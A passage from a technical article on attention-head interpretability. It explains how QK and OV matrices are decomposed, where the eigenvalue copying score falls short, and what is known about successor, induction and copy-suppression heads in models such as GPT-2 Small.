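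In the second step, heads attend from the last "Aunt" to "Sally". The largest terms combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their scores. When they removed these features, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

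They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when the attention patterns of all other heads were held fixed.

The prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why one pair of directions isn't always enough. It ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two large interactions draw attention to the earlier "Sue". With invented sizes, the terms look like this:

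| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms. A table with this pattern has rank at least 2, as in the "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" example, so W_QK does too. They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the destination token is.

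The same method partly explained how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this attention comes from the query bias, so it occurs in any context, but it is stronger when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues checked the feature's role by weakening it on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the autoencoders' errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

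A list of terms explains one score in one text, and the head's general rule may be different. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from "776" to "1" when the year 1776 is split into these two tokens. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

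The list also explains the score for one source position, but not how that position competes with others for attention. We could instead list the terms of the difference between two scores, x_dest^T W_QK (x_source − x_other), but we would have to choose which other position to compare against. ACC++ handles this competition better because it recomputes the softmax over all sources whenever it removes a signal.

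Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn a small set of one-dimensional matches that sum to a head's whole attention pattern, and reported preliminary results in Anthropic's *Progress on Attention*. Each learned query direction interacts only with its own key direction. They couldn't reproduce the patterns well with far fewer than d_head matches active at a time. In almost every variant, about a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed pattern, and adding more features didn't help. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for induction on surnames, but Jermyn and colleagues suspect that rank-one matches are not enough.

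This can be consistent with the finding that most ACC++ signals use a single direction, because ACC++ identifies only what it takes to push one high attention weight below a threshold. Reproducing a whole pattern also requires the right scores at all the other positions, in every text, and a head may well need many more directions for that.

### Input and output directions of the OV matrix

The singular value decomposition of W_OV has the same form, W_OV = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_k^T, but here the vectors stand for reading and writing. Before the attention weight is applied, the head writes

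W_OV x_source = sum over k of σ_k (v_k · x_source) u_k

Each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ in the singular value decomposition of the OV matrix measures how much of v_k the source token's vector contains and writes that amount, scaled by σ_k, along u_k. When a head copies "plural" from "dogs" to "bark" in "the dogs bark", both vectors are the "plural" direction. The two vectors can also differ. For example, a head might read a direction for French cities and write one for the word "France".

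In 2022 researchers began to read these directions as lists of tokens. Multiplying v_k^T by W_E gives one number per token, which is large for tokens whose embeddings have a large component along v_k. W_U u_k gives the change that the output direction u_k would cause in each logit. Like the expanded matrices, the input list is easiest to justify for a head in the first layer. The output list covers only the direct effect on the prediction. If a head writes something for a later head to use, the tokens in its output list may look like nonsense, which could explain why Oskin failed to read head outputs as words.

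Later work therefore compares what one head writes with what another reads. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) decomposed heads in this way and found low-rank channels in the weights that connect heads several layers apart. In GPT-2, one of these channels is a three-dimensional subspace that represents an item's position in a list. Moving a vector through the subspace changes which item the model picks. Long lists crowd this small space, which helps explain why the model has trouble copying the right item from them and why the order of the items matters. The vocabulary lists alone wouldn't have revealed this subspace, since a position in a list doesn't correspond to any particular token.

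Features can replace singular vectors here too. Suppose feature f_s is active at the source with strength a_s, and feature f_t is active at the destination, one layer later, with strength a_t. Kamath and colleagues compute a head's contribution to the link between them as

a_s a_t (f_t^T W_OV f_s) × attention weight

If the strengths are 2 and 1, the bracket is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, then the head contributes 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Another head with the same strengths and bracket but a weight of 0.05 contributes only 0.05. Comparing these contributions shows which heads carry a link, and QK attributions can then explain why those heads attended where they did.

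The formula requires features at every layer. If a link spanned ten layers with twelve heads each, and information could pass through one head or none in each layer, there would be 13^10 routes, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that every link crosses only one layer. The drawback is that the links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

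The number of directions a head moves together seems to vary widely. A skip-trigram needs one, while copying arbitrary tokens needs many. Jermyn and colleagues looked for two distinct groups by clustering features that different combinations of heads carry, but found a smooth range from many small clusters to a few large ones. Describing W_OV as a list of separate one-dimensional features may therefore split up a single operation, such as copying.

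Describing the two matrices separately may also miss a connection between them. Jermyn and colleagues had a model learn one set of features together with how those features move between positions, and another set without regard to attention. The second set was harder to interpret and, over most of the range they tested, reproduced the attention layer's effect no better than the first. They conclude that the conditions for attending and the information moved are probably linked in trained models. Mathematically, a head can combine any W_QK with any W_OV, but training adjusts both for the same task.

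## Copying heads and the eigenvalue test

Copying is very common in small models. In the one-layer attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, most heads devote much of their capacity to copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the logits of those tokens. Copying can be seen in the largest entries of an expanded OV matrix, but a single number that measures it would be more convenient. Elhage and colleagues proposed one based on eigenvalues. It often agrees with other evidence, but some heads get a perfect score without copying, and some very regular heads score zero.

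### The argument

Write M for the expanded OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E. Its input has one number per token and stands for what the head attends to. Its output also has one number per token and gives the change in each logit. Because the two lists have the same format, it makes sense to look for inputs that M maps to multiples of themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. If M v = λv and λ is a positive real number, then v is a mix of tokens, and attending to this mix raises the logits of the same mix.
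2. If a head copied every token with equal strength, M would be a positive multiple of the identity and all its eigenvalues would be positive. A real head can only approximate this, with up to d_head positive eigenvalues and zeros for the rest.
3. A random matrix has, on average, as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones.
4. A head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is therefore unlikely to have got them by chance, and copying would explain them.

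The mix in the first step usually includes negative amounts of some tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "he" and "she", and M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Attending to "he" raises "he" and lowers "she", and attending to "she" does the opposite. In a real vocabulary, the positive and negative sides could be large sets, such as plural and singular words, or one side could be a single word in its various capitalizations.

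The third step is easy to prove for an untrained model. Training usually starts from random weights for which W_O and −W_O are equally likely, and replacing W_O with −W_O reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so neither sign can be more common on average. Elhage and colleagues relate the rest of the eigenvalue distribution to the theory of Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The theory doesn't apply directly to M, which is a product of several matrices, but the eigenvalues of their untrained heads looked similar.

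The fourth step is the weakest, because things other than copying can also produce positive eigenvalues.

### One number per head

The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

copying score = (sum of λ_k) / (sum of |λ_k|)

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula, and Olsson and colleagues describe the same ratio in words. The ratio is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The pair 1 ± i, for example, adds 2 to the numerator and 2.83 to the denominator, so a head with no other nonzero eigenvalues would score 0.71.

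Some descriptions of the score are slightly wrong. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the number of positive real eigenvalues. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives the correct formula but calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues. If a head has the eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1, a quarter are positive, but the score is 7/13, or about 0.54, because eigenvalues with larger absolute values count for more.

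A head with d_head = 64 has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which one can compute from a 64 by 64 matrix. For a Ginibre matrix of that size, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.5/64, or 0.02, so even a score of 0.2 would be very unusual for random weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded from the scores that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, and reading the expanded matrices by hand gave them the same impression.

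The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, so the numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, which are each token's effect on its own logit. The score is therefore positive exactly when tokens raise their own logits on average. This average gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones such as "the".

### A perfect score without copying

A head can score 1 on the eigenvalue test without copying. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and M has the rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1. The first column is (−1, 2), so attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2. Attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 3 and raises its own by 4. The head therefore raises the second token's logit and lowers the first's, whichever token it attends to.

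The eigenvectors show how this can happen. They are (3, −2) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 2, and they are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. The first token is a difference between multiples of them:

(1, 0) = (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1)

M leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second:

(3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2)

The two parts nearly cancel at the start, so doubling one of them makes the first coordinate negative. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, each diagonal entry would be a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it couldn't be negative when all the eigenvalues are positive.

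The trace fixes only the average of the diagonal entries. Here the entries −1 and 4 add up to 3, as the eigenvalues do. Their average must therefore be 1.5, but one of them can still be negative. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 diagonal entries and only 64 nonzero eigenvalues, so many of the entries could be negative even when the eigenvalues are positive.

Elhage and colleagues mention such cases. They say a matrix with positive eigenvalues is "copying on average", and they treat the score as strong evidence but not proof. Nemecek (2023), in *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads*, concludes from positive real eigenvalues that the OV matrix must be symmetric and positive definite. The example disproves this, since it has positive eigenvalues but isn't symmetric.

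No ordinary head copies every mix of tokens. Like W_QK, M is a product of two thin matrices, so O'Desky's result about W_QK also applies to M. Unless the two factors are specially related, the symmetric part of M has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Some mix v therefore makes v^T M v negative, which means that attending to v lowers the logits of its own tokens on balance, even if the head has a score of 1.

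Another weakness comes from the final softmax. Adding a constant to a column of M has no effect on the predicted probabilities, but it can change the score. Consider a head that swaps two tokens, with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0):

| Version of the swapping head | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| With 1 added to every entry | 3 and −1 | 0.5 |
| With each column's mean subtracted | 0 and −1 | −1 |

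All three versions make the same predictions. Subtracting each column's mean first removes the ambiguity and gives this head a score of −1, which is sensible because the head makes the attended token less likely. But this correction doesn't help with the head that always favours the second token, which still scores 1.

### Successor heads

A head that maps each day of the week to the next would raise "Tuesday" by 1 when it attends to "Monday", and "Monday" by 1 when it attends to "Sunday". Applying this part of M seven times returns every day to itself, so every eigenvalue satisfies λ^7 = 1. The seven solutions are evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane. Their real parts are 1, 0.62, 0.62, −0.22, −0.22, −0.90 and −0.90, which add up to 0.

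This head follows a regular rule, yet it gets the same score as a typical random matrix. Its diagonal is also zero, because no day raises its own logit. If a list has an end, the score is undefined. For example, a head that maps 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on up to 200, and has no output for 200, gives zero after 200 applications, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the score is 0/0. A low score correctly indicates that these heads don't copy, but a head with a low score can still have a clear function.

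Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads of this kind in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test uses lists of numbers, number words, days, months, letters and similar sequences. For each token, they check whether the head raises the logit of the token that follows it in the list more than that of any other token in the list. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. The test ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a head could pass it while raising unrelated tokens even more. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a successor score of about 87% for head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, on the numerals from 1 to 97.

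Gould and colleagues studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features that represent the last digit of a token's position in its list. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", but also on "February", "second" and "twelve". When they passed one of these features through the head, it mostly raised the logits of numbers ending in the next digit.

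Editing the features also changed what the head does. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head favour "eighth" over the other ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally favours larger numbers. They didn't work for days or letters. So the weekday cycle is a simplification of what these heads do, and the eigenvalue score of a real successor head would also depend on how it treats every other token.

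Attention patterns aren't a reliable way to find successor heads. According to Gould and colleagues, successor heads attend to the latest item in the sequence, which is often the current token. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for this pattern in three models that continue sequences about equally well, with 76% to 81% accuracy. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the top candidates gave the current token at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% to the previous token and 7% to the current one.

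### Copying a property or part of a word

Some heads copy grammatical features rather than specific tokens. In models slightly larger than the ones in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

Whether these heads get a high score depends on which tokens have the property. Suppose a head reads one direction and writes one direction. Let the vector a contain how strongly the head reads each token, and the vector b how much its output raises each token's logit. Then M = b a^T, and its only possible nonzero eigenvalue is the dot product a · b. If both vectors are (−1, −1, 1, 1) for the tokens "dog", "cat", "dogs" and "cats", the eigenvalue is 4 and the score is 1, even though attending to "dogs" raises the logit for "cats" as much as the logit for "dogs".

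But suppose the head reads number only from nouns and affects only verbs, so that attending to "dogs" raises "bark" and lowers "barks". Then a and b have no tokens in common, so their dot product is 0 and the score is undefined. The head may still read and write the same "plural" direction in the residual stream.

Tokenization causes a similar problem. "Ralph" with a space before it is usually a single token, but without the space it can split into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Most people would call this copying, but it adds nothing to the diagonal of M, because the source and the output are different tokens.

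### Measuring copying in other ways

Two measures based on the diagonal of M can replace the eigenvalue score. One is the share of tokens with a positive diagonal entry. The other is the rank of each diagonal entry in its column, which should be at or near the top if the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonals of their heads leaned strongly towards positive values. They also suggest counting how often a token is among the k tokens it raises most, since variants with different capitalization or an added space may rank just as high.

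The measures give different results for the toy heads:

| Head | Eigenvalue score | Positive diagonal entries | Own logit raised most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every token equally | 1 | All | All tokens |
| Always favours the second of two tokens | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 tokens |
| Maps each weekday to the next | 0 | None | No tokens |
| Copies number between four nouns | 1 | All | All tokens, tied with one other |

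One advantage of ranks is that adding a constant to a column doesn't change them. They also give a separate result for each token, so they show which tokens a head fails to copy. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) use ranks to study a suppression head, checking whether each diagonal entry is among the ten lowest in its column. But ranks ignore size, so a head that raises a token's own logit only slightly more than it raises thousands of others would do as well as one that raises it alone.

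Olsson and colleagues tested copying more directly by running models on sequences of random tokens and checking whether heads raise the logits of the tokens they attend to. In small attention-only models, the results correlate well with the eigenvalue score. This is good evidence for the score, because the score is computed from the weights alone and could easily have failed to match what the heads do.

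However, test sequences can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues forgot to put a start-of-sequence token before the sequences they used to measure copying. They say that without this token, some heads that match prefixes in real text would have had unusually low scores.

### The effective embedding

W_E is often the wrong input for heads in models with MLP layers, because the first MLP layer adds its own description of each token to the residual stream before later heads read it. McDougall and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 Small still depends on the original embedding after that point. On 3,000 documents, the model's average loss was 3.047, and it fell slightly to 3.044 when they subtracted the embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer.

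They therefore use an effective embedding, the first MLP layer's output for each token, calculated with attention removed so that no other token can influence it. Replacing W_E with this matrix in W_U W_OV W_E still gives one row and one column per token, so the eigenvalue score and the diagonal measures work as before. Gould and colleagues used the same replacement for successor heads and found the last-digit features in the first MLP layer's output.

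One possible reason GPT-2 Small relies on this output is that the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The direct path from embedding to logits is then W_E^T W_E, which is symmetric, so it would have to raise "Barack" after "Obama" as much as it raises "Obama" after "Barack". Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the embeddings, so the direct path also pushes the model to repeat the current token. If the first MLP layer gives each token a new vector, these constraints don't apply to later layers.

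Like the raw embedding, the effective embedding leaves out whatever earlier heads have moved to a position from other tokens.

### Matching on the query-key side

Eigenvalues can also show whether a head attends to matching tokens. If the expanded QK matrix, W_E^T W_QK W_E, has a positive eigenvalue, some mix of tokens gets a positive attention score with itself. A head with mostly positive QK eigenvalues tends to attend to copies of the current token, with the same exceptions as for the OV circuit.

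An induction head needs a shifted version of this, which matches the destination token with the token before the source. Let W_OV^prev be the OV matrix of the previous-token head it depends on, and suppose that this earlier head attends fully to the previous token. At the source position it writes W_OV^prev W_E t_prev, where t_prev is the token before the source. Using this as the source vector gives one part of the attention score's numerator:

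t_dest^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_prev

If the matrix in brackets has positive eigenvalues, the score tends to be high when the token before the source matches the destination token. The induction head's own OV matrix should also have positive eigenvalues, because the head has to copy the token it attends to.

Elhage and colleagues plotted each head in their two-layer model by two eigenvalue scores, one for matching and one for copying. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

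Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because they composed strongly with the previous-token head, and the matrix in brackets describes that same composition. The test isn't circular because, as they point out, strong composition doesn't have to be positive. They measured strength with a norm, and replacing W_QK with −W_QK leaves the norm the same but makes every positive eigenvalue negative. The head would then avoid the tokens it should attend to. The norm also doesn't involve the induction head's OV matrix, so a large norm is no reason to expect a high copying score.

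The bug in the original composition figure makes the two measurements more similar than Elhage and colleagues intended, but it doesn't undermine this reply. One version of the faulty norm gives the size of the small matrix W_K W_OV^prev W_Q^T, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_QK W_OV^prev. Negating this small matrix reverses the signs of its eigenvalues but leaves its norm unchanged.

Other evidence doesn't depend on how they chose the heads. When Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times, the induction heads attended to the expected positions. Olsson and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, how much prefix matching a head does on test sequences correlates well with the trace of its previous-token QK term.

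### A naming task with eight tokens

Adhikari used the scores on models with a vocabulary of six names and two markers. Each sequence contains two names, then one of them again, and the model has to give the other name at a final marker. This is a simplified version of the name-completion task that researchers have studied in GPT-2 Small. A one-layer attention-only model with a single head copied both names and gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads (d_head = 4), the model solved the task perfectly.

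The first head's output is close to the sum of the two names, and the second's is close to the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the outputs raises the correct name, while the contributions to the wrong one roughly cancel. The OV eigenvalues fit this account. Adhikari classifies the first head as a copying head. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive real, and the other half are complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as copying combined with subtraction.

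The QK scores are −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second. The first head's main eigenvalues are −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i, which nearly cancel. Adhikari concludes that the first head's attention is roughly neutral and that the second head strongly inhibits attention to some tokens.

These QK scores are hard to interpret, though, because the model has one layer and answers only at the final marker. Of the eight rows in its expanded QK matrix, only the marker's row can affect the answer, but the eigenvalues depend on all eight, including how names attend to other names. The matrix also leaves out position, which matters because the first head attends in much the same way when all the names share one embedding. The QK test suits induction heads better because any token can be their destination.

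### Larger models

Ji-An and colleagues computed copying scores for all the heads in GPT-2 Small, eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Computing both a copying score and a matching score for every head in Llama 3 8B took only about ten minutes.

To measure matching, they gave the models a list of 100 common words twice and calculated the share of a head's attention that goes to tokens right after an earlier copy of the current token. They expect an induction head to have a high matching score and a positive copying score. However, they used the raw embedding W_E in M, and these models have MLP layers. If later heads in these models mostly read the first MLP layer's output, as they do in GPT-2 Small, the copying scores may be misleading.

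Some later studies identify induction heads by attention alone. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) repeats a sequence and measures how much each token in the second copy attends to its match in the first copy or to the token after that match. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head.

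A high matching score doesn't guarantee that a head is important. *Reading Without a Reader* also compares the effect of removing the top induction head with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the top head harmed the model's ability to complete repeated sequences significantly more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP layer at the same depth reduced this ability by 2.16 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.41 for removing the head.

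Matching scores also don't depend on what a head writes. A head that attends to B after A B … A and then lowers B's logit would get the same matching score as an induction head, and only its OV matrix would show the difference.

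## Heads that suppress the token they attend to

A suppression head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The diagonal entries of its expanded OV matrix are mostly negative. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they tend to be negative too. A head that lowered every attended token equally would have an eigenvalue score of −1.

The score can mislead here just as it can for copying, so ranking each diagonal entry within its column is safer.

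Some heads may also use negative eigenvalues to erase what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, which can have nothing to do with predictions. The relevant eigenvalues are then those of W_OV itself, because the erased information needn't correspond to any token.

### Erasing earlier writing

Suppose the residual vector at some position contains c times a direction f, and W_OV f = λf. If a head attends to its own position with weight A, it adds Aλc times f. Leaving layer normalization aside, what remains is

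c (1 + Aλ) f

With λ = −1 and full attention, f disappears. With the same λ and an attention weight of 0.5, half of f remains. With λ = −2 and full attention, f becomes −f.

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. They conjectured that these heads free up space in the residual stream, perhaps only in certain contexts.

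Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a four-layer model. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output b remained in the residual vector a at later points, using the ratio (a · b) / ‖b‖². The ratio was about 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to b, and together they removed a median of 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted b from the vectors these six heads use to compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that the heads respond to b.

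Erasure can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by W_U to estimate its effect on the logits. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and by this method the first-layer head seems to favour "bottom" over "top". But the estimate stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, so the head wasn't responding to the prompt. Later heads cancel much of what it writes, and on ordinary text they removed on average about 61% of its apparent contribution to the difference between the top two logits.

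This example covers only one head in one small model, and it doesn't fully confirm the 2021 conjecture. If the first-layer head writes nearly the same vector at every position, as the cupboard test suggests, later heads could read that vector from any position and wouldn't need to attend to their own.

Whole layers may erase information too. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, the first two layers remove the input token from its original directions and store it in others. A vector added before the second layer keeps a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one added in the last third keeps up to eight tenths.

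### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-known suppression head is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero), written 10.7. Researchers studying how the model completes sentences with names found that this head lowers the logit of the correct name, which seemed strange for a trained model. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in larger models that attend to the token that followed an earlier match and make it less likely, the opposite of what induction heads do.

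In 2023 McDougall and colleagues explained both observations by a mechanism they called copy suppression. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

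Head 10.7 reads the identity of "love" at the earlier position and writes against a prediction that other components have made at "and", whereas an erasing head reads the same vector it counteracts.

McDougall and colleagues first checked whether this happens in ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head helped the model most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps occurred: a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions before layer 10, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

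They then looked for the same mechanism in the weights. For the OV circuit, they replaced the raw embedding with the first MLP layer's output, called the effective embedding. For 84.70% of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their", which a model has little reason to copy.

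The head behaves similarly on real text. In 78% of cases where it gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The most suppressed token was often a variant of the attended one. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it suppressed "prison" most.

### Matching a prediction, not a token

On the QK side, the question is whether the head attends to the token that the model is about to predict. If earlier layers predict "love" at the position of "and", the residual vector there should have a large component along the unembedding vector for "love", which is the row for "love" in W_U. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as the destination vectors and effective embeddings as the source vectors. Writing E for the matrix of effective embeddings, the scores are

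W_U W_QK E

Each row of this matrix represents a predicted token, and each column a source token. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows. So for nearly every token, a prediction of that token (such as "love"), taken alone, gives the same token the highest attention score in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the unembedding vector for "love" is also its raw embedding. So a simpler explanation to rule out is that the head just attends from one "love" to an earlier "love", whatever the model predicts.

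As a control, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for both the query and the key. If the head simply matched identical tokens, the diagonal should still stand out, because later layers mostly rely on the effective embedding to identify the current token. For head 10.7, the diagonal entries ranked much lower than before. For a layer 3 head known to attend to duplicate tokens, they ranked higher. Head 10.7 therefore matches predictions with tokens, rather than simply matching tokens with each other.

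### Keeping only the mechanism

To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They started from the vectors that the head writes from each source token and applied two restrictions:

- The OV restriction keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowers that token's logit.
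- The QK restriction keeps only the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the destination. It replaces the others with their averages.

They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect that survives is

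1 − (divergence under the restrictions) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

For example, if removing the head gave an average divergence of 0.05 and restricting it gave 0.01, the restrictions would preserve 80% of its effect. The table also includes two stricter tests of the attention side, which left the output side unrestricted.

| What remains of head 10.7 | Share of its effect preserved |
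|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| OV restriction only | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | 95.2% |
| Attention recomputed using only unembedding vectors in the query | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for each token | 61% |

The QK restriction behind the 95.2% figure selects which source tokens count but keeps the head's real attention weights for them, so it doesn't test whether the idealized calculation can produce those weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the query's component along each source token's unembedding vector, they preserved just 25% of the effect. Adding related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalized word, which suggests that the head was still doing copy suppression and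 the test missed it.

Real residual vectors contain more than the idealized setup assumes. On text where the head matters most, it gave its two most-attended tokens an average weight of 0.21 each. Reducing their source vectors to the effective embedding lowered this weight by a median of 0.09. On the query side, the components that predict a name also write a part perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector. In the naming task, this perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the head's attention than the unembedding vector did, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. In 11.10, the other main suppression head of GPT-2 Small, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that the most important query components respond to prepositions and verbs, and the most important key component responds to names.

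The two restrictions together preserve 82% of the head's effect when measured by average change in the model's loss, but only 45% when measured by average absolute change. Across completions, the head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, so errors in opposite directions can cancel in the first average but not in the second. The KL divergence gives little weight to changes in the logit of a very unlikely token, even when that token is correct.

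Finally, the baseline for the 76.9% figure is well above zero. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high as head 10.7. All the figures cover only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. I think they are good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, but they don't fully explain when it attends or how strongly.

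### What suppression does to ablation studies

Researchers often judge how important a component is by removing it and measuring how much the model's output changes. Copy suppression distorts this measurement. Suppose some heads raise the correct name's logit by 3, and a suppression head responds by lowering it by 1. Removing the first group leaves the suppression head with nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 2, although the removed heads contributed 3.

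This is one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. McDougall and colleagues measured it in the naming task by removing the three heads that mainly copy the correct name to the output and adding up how much every later head's contribution changed in favour of that name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total. They also used text with unrelated names to change only what these two heads receive from the name-copying heads. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the sentence.

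Much of the rest came from backup heads. Unlike suppressing heads, they attend less to a name while other heads are predicting it and more once that prediction is gone, and they raise the name's logit. The 39% applies to one task and one intervention, so it isn't a general estimate of how much self-repair is due to suppression.

Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 doesn't suppress a predicted token, the prediction remains and head 11.10 can suppress it instead. Searching only for components that favour the correct answer will miss both heads, even though they affect the size of the model's preference for that answer.

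### Suppressing and copying in the same layer

A suppression head can be in the same layer as the head it counteracts. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained small models with one attention layer and no MLP layers to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Given the shorter list 8, 3, 5, such a model should output 3, 5, 8. Its heads attend to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it.

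In models with two heads, what each head did depended on how far apart the numbers in the training lists were. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, each head copied its own ranges of numbers. When Urdshals and Urdshals used lists with an average gap of 2.2, one head copied every number, while the other had a negative OV diagonal across the whole vocabulary. The two heads had similar QK matrices, so they attended to much the same numbers.

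Because both heads are in the same layer, the suppression head can't read the copying head's output. Only the last step of the GPT-2 mechanism, lowering the attended token's logit, is clearly the same.

The two heads also affect confidence differently. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 Small's predictions less concentrated on a few tokens, whereas most heads make them more concentrated. In the sorting model, replacing the suppression head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and made the predictions less concentrated, so the head had been making the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it in a language model that is often wrong and raising it in a sorting model that is almost always right.

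It isn't obvious how suppression could raise confidence. If the two heads had identical attention patterns, and OV matrices that were exactly opposite except in size, the suppression head would just weaken the copying head. The benefit must therefore come from other differences in their attention patterns or OV matrices.

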